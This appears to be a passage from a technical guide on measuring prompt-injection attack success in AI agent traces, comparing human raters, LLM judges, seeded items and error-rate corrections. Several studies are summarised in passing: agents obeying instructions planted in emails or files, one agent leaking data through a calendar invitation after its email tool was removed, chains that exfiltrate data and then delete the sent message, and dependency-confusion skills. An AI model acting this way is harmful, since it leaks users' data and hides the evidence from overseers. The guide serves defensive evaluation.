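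The tests also make mistakes. In one case the dataset contained only 23 lines of a 129-line function, and the faulty line was in the missing part, so the extract ran without a problem. In two other cases, the test entered the function but never reached the code the patch had changed. Two of the paper's authors reviewed 581 test decisions without knowing the agent's verdicts, and supported at least 90% of them in every group. They used evidence the agent had collected and criteria they had helped write, so they may have missed some of the same errors as the agent.

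A test that triggers a defect is much stronger evidence than one that does not, because one working input is enough to show the defect, while a test that finds nothing may have tried the wrong inputs. Zhang and Chen therefore reject a label only if the test ran the disputed code under suitable conditions and the source code explains why no defect occurred. The same reasoning applies to a security team's own checks. An invoice in the mail server's log proves that data left, but an empty log proves little if the agent could have uploaded the invoice instead.

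### High agreement and a missed escalation

Three judges can agree closely and still make the same error on the most severe attacks. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) graded agent traces on a seven-level severity scale. Level 0 means no harm, level 4 means the effect reached another person or an outside address, level 5 means someone gained new access, and level 6 means an escalating chain of harmful actions. A program assigned levels from the recorded tool calls, and three language models from different companies graded 188 of the same traces.

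Krippendorff's alpha among the three models was 0.91. Each model matched the program's exact level on 86% to 97% of traces. But all the models gave level 4 to the only three traces that the program had placed at level 6. These were too few to affect the overall figures much, and adding the program's grades as a fourth rater raised alpha slightly, to 0.92.

The instructions may have contributed to the problem. They told the models to grade the single worst outcome, but level 6 depends on several actions together. The typical chain sent data to an outside address and then deleted the sent message. The study's table of tool effects puts sending the data at level 4 and deleting an email at level 3, so a model checking for increasing severity could reasonably have assigned level 4. As with the disputed hijack, the program applied its rule consistently, but that doesn't prove its label is correct.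 Whether the models or the program were right, the models' agreement with each other could not have revealed the problem.

### What execution checks miss

In the same study, an execution check missed a harm. One defence removed the agent's tool for sending email, and the attack success rate reported by the benchmark fell from 40% to 0%. In one of the 55 defended runs, however, the agent created a calendar event called "Important message!" and invited the attacker's address. The benchmark checked for an email, so it recorded a successful defence. Owiredu-Ashley's program caught the leak because it searched every tool call for the attacker's address. It could not have detected an attack with no fixed address to search for, so the study left out one such attack.

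A program detects only the harms that someone has coded it to detect. A person reading the trace might have noticed the strange invitation without being told to look for one, which is the best reason to keep engineers on the panel even when a program can check most outcomes.

Execution checks also provide little evidence of intent, such as whether an agent that sent nothing had recognised the attack. Ahmed and Abbas tested four models, one of which produced no valid record for any of its 45 requests, and they do not count this as resistance. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that operate Android apps, uses an LLM judge when the final state of the phone cannot settle the outcome of a run. A human expert relabelled 76 of these runs and agreed with the judge on 70. The six disagreements were mostly about whether the agent had read and processed the planted text before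 it stopped.

A log can show that a file left the system without showing whether its contents were sensitive or whether the user would have approved. *ASPI* (2026), a study of planted instructions, checks whether attacks succeeded with fixed programs where it can, and with an LLM judge where success depends on the meaning of a message or on partial completion. It counts an attack as successful if there is concrete evidence that the agent carried out at least part of the attacker's goal.

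People can also check the programs' verdicts. In *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), for example, reviewers inspected a sample of traces from all six risk areas to see whether the automatic verdicts matched the unsafe behaviour they were meant to detect.

### Traces with known answers

A team can measure its panel's errors directly by mixing in seeded items, which are traces whose correct labels the team already knows. Suppose the engineers label a set of seeded successful attacks without knowing which traces are seeded, and the majority labels every one a success. Then, with 95% confidence, the majority's miss rate for attacks like these is below 5% after 59 seeded attacks and below 10% after 30, the same limits as for a unanimous panel's split rate.

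Seeded items can reveal errors that all raters share, which measuring agreement would miss. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) tested a scanner for agent skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. Bhardwaj generated 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills for the benchmark, so the correct labels are known. The scanner caught 250 of the malicious skills and raised no false alarms. But it missed all eight that relied on dependency confusion, a trick in which a malicious package takes the name of a company's internal one, and three copies of the scanner would have agreed that those eight were safe.

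Constructed items may be easier or harder than real ones. Bhardwaj notes that the harmless skills contained nothing suspicious, whereas real skills routinely run other programs and connect to the internet, so the absence of false alarms may not hold for real skills. Each malicious skill also used a single type of attack. If a security team's constructed items include only obvious leaks by email, a perfect score is no evidence of accuracy on leaks through calendar invitations.

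The team must also confirm what happened in each seeded run. Planting an instruction in an email does not mean that the agent followed it, and the first grading program in the Model Context Protocol study wrongly treated the planted text as evidence of an attack. The team should establish the known answer by checking a log or the state of the system before the engineers see the trace.

Seeding covers only attacks the team has thought of, so some ordinary traces are worth checking as well, especially those on which everyone answered no. If five of the 84 such traces in the running example were really successful attacks, a careful investigation of 20 chosen at random would have a 75% chance of finding at least one. Investigating 40 would raise the chance to 96%. The investigators should use evidence the panel did not have, such as server logs, or bring in someone from another team, because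 the same engineers rereading the same traces would probably answer no again.

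## Using a small panel to check an automated judge

Three engineers can label a few hundred traces, but agent benchmarks now produce tens of thousands. Many teams therefore have an LLM judge label every trace and ask a few people to check a sample. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 as the main judge of 25,728 agent runs, backed by three other models and a human check. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label 3,168 attacked runs of shopping agents. People relabelled a random half and agreed with 90.66% of GPT-5's attack-success labels. The human check in *MobileWorldSafety* covered only 76 runs, so its 92% agreement has a 95% interval of roughly 84% to 97%.

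### Three raters and two automated graders

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents working in a command-line terminal obey instructions planted in files, logs and other material they read. The study collected 41,824 attacked runs from 19 models. GPT-4o-mini read each trace and judged whether the agent was compromised, while a rule-based verifier looked for concrete evidence, such as changed credentials. In runs without defences, the judge counted an average of 19.6% as compromised and the verifier 15.4%.

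Three people then labelled 219 traces without seeing the judge's verdicts. They recorded whether the agent complied with the planted instruction, recognised and refused it, or was unaffected. Partial or failed compliance still counted as compliance, but merely quoting or discussing the instruction did not. All three labelled 186 of the traces, and two labelled each of the other 33, for a total of 624 labels.

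| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One rater and another | 0.85 (0.80 to 0.90); 0.82 to 0.90 by pair |
| Majority of three LLM judges and human consensus | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone and human consensus | 0.53 |
| Rule-based verifier and GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 |

The 0.92 is for a committee of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which graded only 2,996 traces. The published rate of 19.6% comes from GPT-4o-mini alone, which missed 24 of the 60 traces that the raters labelled as compliance. When Nguyen and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini again on 388 traces, it gave the same verdict only 90.2% of the time.

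Nguyen and colleagues compared the verifier only with GPT-4o-mini, so the 0.62 doesn't show which of the two is closer to the human labels. The verifier and GPT-4o-mini disagreed on 10.8% of runs, and in three quarters of these only GPT-4o-mini flagged a compromise. A manual review of 50 disagreements suggested that in such cases the agent had usually begun to comply without leaving the evidence the verifier checks for. When only the verifier flagged a compromise, the usual cause was an ordinary file write or download that happened to match its rules.

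The gap between 0.92 and 0.53 probably overstates the difference between the committee and the single judge. The committee split on only 9% of the traces it graded, but Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 of their 219 traces from those splits. Judging by the published agreement between pairs of judges, the other two judges outvoted GPT-4o-mini on 29% to 43% of the splits. If the majority was usually right, GPT-4o-mini would have made some 30 to 40 errors on these 100 traces alone, about as many as the 37 it made on all 211 traces in the error breakdown. Its kappa on ordinary traces could therefore be well above 0.53.

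The two figures also seem to come from different sets of traces. The committee's published precision and recall are consistent with 40 correct detections, 3 false alarms and 2 misses. Given those counts, a kappa of 0.918 implies a total of about 150 traces. The single judge's figures are consistent with 215 traces. A table of counts for both judges on the same traces would have allowed a direct comparison.

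### Why a judge can agree with a panel better than its members do

The committee agrees more closely with the human consensus (kappa 0.92) than the raters agree with one another (0.85). As with the web-attack scores, agreeing with a consensus is easier than agreeing with one person, so the higher kappa does not mean that the committee is better than a human rater.

For example, two engineers who are each right 95% of the time and make independent mistakes have a kappa of 0.81 with each other when half the attacks succeeded. An equally accurate judge has a kappa of 0.89 with the majority label of three such engineers.

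The same calculation can be adapted to INFUSE, where about 28% of the labelled traces were compromised. If the raters' errors were independent and equally common in both directions, a fourth rater of the same quality would have a kappa of about 0.91 with the consensus. The committee, a majority vote of three models, therefore did about as well as one more human rater would.

A fair test of the judge against a human rater compares both with the remaining raters. Comparing each rater with the full consensus would favour the raters, because their own votes helped to decide it.

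### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a formal test on this idea. With three engineers, it works as follows:

1. Leave out one engineer. On each trace, score the judge and this engineer by the share of the other two engineers who gave the same label.
2. Give the judge a point if its score is at least as high as the engineer's, and give the engineer a point if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. In a tie, both get a point.
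3. Subtract the judge's share of points from the engineer's. If a one-sided t-test shows that the difference is below a cost allowance, the judge wins against this engineer.
4. Repeat this for the other two engineers, using stricter significance thresholds to allow for the three tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of engineers the judge beats. The judge passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

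The cost allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge is than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. An allowance of 0.2 is generous. With yes/no labels, a trace affects the difference only if the judge and the engineer disagree and the other two engineers agree with each other. Suppose this happens on 16 of 100 traces, and the other two side with the engineer on 12 and with the judge on 4. The difference is 0.08, which is significantly below 0.2, so the judge wins even though the other two sided with the engineer three times as often. It would not win with an allowance of 0.1, because 0.08 is not significantly below that.

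Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters. With two, leaving one out makes the other's labels the standard, and the test shows only whether the judge or the omitted rater is closer to those labels.

With three raters, the winning rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the judge must beat at least two engineers to pass, and the result against one of them can decide the outcome. In a dataset on emotional support for queer teenagers, GPT-4o had a winning rate of 0.75 when compared with all four experts. When Calderon and colleagues repeatedly drew three experts and 100 items at random, its average winning rate was 0.55, which means it must have failed in at least one draw in six. Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing judges by their average share of points instead, because it can take many more values.

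Rare attacks cause a more serious problem, because a judge that never detects an attack can still get a perfect winning rate. This happens in the running example if the judge outputs no for all 100 traces and the lone dissents are spread evenly among the engineers. Each engineer, when left out, is ahead of the judge on the six unanimous attacks and behind it on the one or two traces where that engineer alone said yes. They tie on every other trace. The engineer's lead is only 0.04 or 0.05, so with an allowance of 0.2 the judge beats all three engineers.

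Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and propose giving rare labels more weight, so that the yes traces and the no traces have equal total weight. The engineers' lead over the always-no judge then grows to roughly 0.25, and the judge fails. A security team should use this weighted version.

Neither version gives a judge credit for finding what the panel missed. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge does best on their test by reproducing the majority label. If a judge correctly reports an attack all three engineers overlooked, it scores lower than each of them on that item.

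### Replacing one person in the group

Another approach is to replace a panel member with the judge and see whether the panel's agreement changes. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, calculate Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people, then replace each person in turn with a language model and recalculate it. They resample the items and test whether the average alpha of the mixed groups is equivalent to that of the all-human group. The test established equivalence for film ratings (p = 0.004). It did not for political fact-checks (p = 0.155), but this does not show that the alphas differed.

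This test checks for differences in both directions, so it can reject a judge for making the group more consistent. It also doesn't suit a panel of three. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports that He and colleagues set the permitted difference by comparing two separate groups of human raters, which takes at least four people.

*AltRA-Test* is a successor to the alternative annotator test and shares all three of its authors. It replaces one randomly chosen label on each item with the judge's label. The judge passes if a bootstrap shows that this lowers alpha by less than a set margin, by default a tenth of the gap between the human alpha and 1. Different people can label different items, so the test would work for ten engineers who split the traces among them.

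For the three engineers, alpha is 0.66 and the margin is 0.034. If the always-no judge replaced one label per trace, alpha would fall to about 0.30. That drop is much larger than the margin, so the judge would fail the test. This is a good reason to base the test on a chance-corrected coefficient.

Omar and colleagues find that about 100 items are often enough to test a judge against human raters, but yes/no labels require more. In their simulations with 200 items, a judge that was better than the human raters passed the test 82% of the time with yes/no labels, and at least 98% of the time with four or more possible labels. They also point out that a bias shared by the judge and the raters limits every test of this kind.

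### What a validation sample supports

Passing such a test does not show how many attacks the judge misses. For that, a team needs the judge's sensitivity, the share of successful attacks it flags, and its specificity, the share of other traces it leaves unflagged. Both are calculated by treating the panel's labels as correct, so any mistakes the whole panel shares will affect both measures.

Suppose the panel finds ten successful attacks among 100 traces, and the judge agrees with the panel on 96 of the 100. The exact 95% interval for its agreement is 90% to 99%. The judge could reach the same 96% agreement by catching all ten attacks and raising four false alarms, or by missing four of the ten and raising no false alarms.

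Even if the judge caught all ten, its sensitivity could be as low as 69%, because a judge with that sensitivity would still catch all ten attacks 2.5% of the time. The table gives exact 95% intervals for larger numbers of attacks.

| Successful attacks in the sample | Sensitivity if the judge catches all | Sensitivity if it catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% to 100% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 20 | 83% to 100% | 68% to 99% |
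| 50 | 93% to 100% | 78% to 97% |
| 100 | 96% to 100% | 82% to 95% |

If 11% of traces are successful attacks, a random sample needs about 450 traces to include 50 of them. In INFUSE, GPT-4o-mini caught 36 of 60 successful attacks (60%), with a confidence interval of 47% to 72%, not adjusted for the oversampling.

A large sample does not help much if a study reports only overall agreement. Wang and colleagues' human check covered 1,584 runs, so the margin of error on their 90.66% agreement is only about ±1.4 percentage points, or somewhat more because the runs repeat the same cases. But the judge and the people disagreed on about 148 runs. The success rate according to people could be anywhere from 9.3 points higher than the judge's, if all of these were attacks the judge missed, to 9.3 points lower, if all were false alarms.

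### Correcting the attack success rate

If a team knows both error rates, it can correct the judge's figure. The traces that the judge flags are a mixture of successful attacks and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

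Suppose a judge flags 12% of traces and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate of successful attacks is 0.07/0.85 = 8.2%. Out of 1,000 traces, about 82 are successful attacks, and the judge flags 74 of them. It also flags 46 of the other 918, for a total of 120. More than a third of the flagged traces are therefore not successful attacks, even though the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both at least 0.90.

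The two error rates are themselves estimates from a small human sample, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected rate, t:

variance of t = [V(observed rate) + (1 − t)² × V(specificity) + t² × V(sensitivity)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

V stands for the variance of each estimate. If the judge labelled 5,000 traces, the approximate 95% intervals are:

| Traces labelled by people | Interval for the corrected rate |
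|---|---|
| None needed, error rates known exactly | 7.2% to 9.3% |
| 50 successful attacks and 100 others | 3.4% to 13.0% |
| 200 successful attacks and 100 others | 3.5% to 13.0% |
| 50 successful attacks and 400 others | 5.6% to 10.9% |

With 150 human labels, the interval for the corrected rate is wide enough to include the uncorrected 12%. Labelling 150 more successful attacks hardly narrows it, while labelling 300 more of the other traces almost halves it. When attacks are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, because the false-alarm rate applies to over 90% of the traces. A team that mainly wants to know how many attacks the judge misses should label more successful attacks instead. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes adjusting the mix of human labels to make the interval for the corrected rate as short as possible.

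The correction works badly for weak judges because the variance grows with the inverse square of sensitivity + specificity − 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that epidemiologists have long warned against using it indiscriminately. In the INFUSE sample, GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity was 0.60 and its specificity about 0.90, so this sum is only 0.50. With these rates, the formula changes the observed 19.6% to 19.7%, because misses and false alarms almost cancel out, but the interval runs from about 11% to 29%. These figures are only illustrative because the rates come from a sample with too many difficult traces.

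*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the judge must at least do better than random guessing. Even a good judge can produce an impossible corrected rate. If the judge with a specificity of 0.95 flagged only 3% of traces, fewer than its expected false alarms, the corrected rate would be −2.4%.

### Making better use of the human labels

For estimating a single attack success rate, the Rogan–Gladen correction may be no more precise than using the human labels alone. Suppose people label 450 random traces and the true rate is 8.2%. Their labels alone give a margin of error of ±2.5 percentage points. Using the same labels to correct the judge's rate over 5,000 traces gives ±2.7 points.

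A second estimator in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses the labels more efficiently. For yes/no labels, it amounts to measuring how many of the judge's verdicts people would uphold. In the example, 62% of flagged traces and 0.9% of unflagged ones are successful attacks. The judge flags 12% of traces, so the estimate is 0.12 × 62% + 0.88 × 0.9% = 8.2%, with a margin of ±1.8 points. This method requires a random sample from the archive that the team is measuring, or weights that correct for a non-random one. It would fail with a set of seeded attacks, where successful attacks are far more common than in the archive.

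The Rogan–Gladen correction can use a separate validation set, but only if the judge's error rates are the same there as in the archive. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. The study used GPT-5.4 to decide whether paired items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the sensitivity was 61/70 and the specificity 91/94. The study resampled the papers 10,000 times, drawing new values for both error rates each time, to get intervals for its corrected rates. This is a sound way to include uncertainty in the error rates, but it still treats them as constant across 65,704 pairs.

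Agent evaluations can easily break this assumption. In INFUSE, GPT-4o-mini was 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards models from its own family than towards others, relative to the other two judges. Defences could cause larger errors. Suppose attacks succeed in 20% of runs with or without a defence, but the successful ones are harder to recognise when the defence is in place, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60. With a specificity of 0.95, the judge would flag 22% of runs without the defence and 16% with it, and the defence would appear to stop more than a quarter of successful attacks. To detect this, the engineers need to label a separate sample of traces from the defended agent, with enough successful attacks to estimate the judge's sensitivity there.
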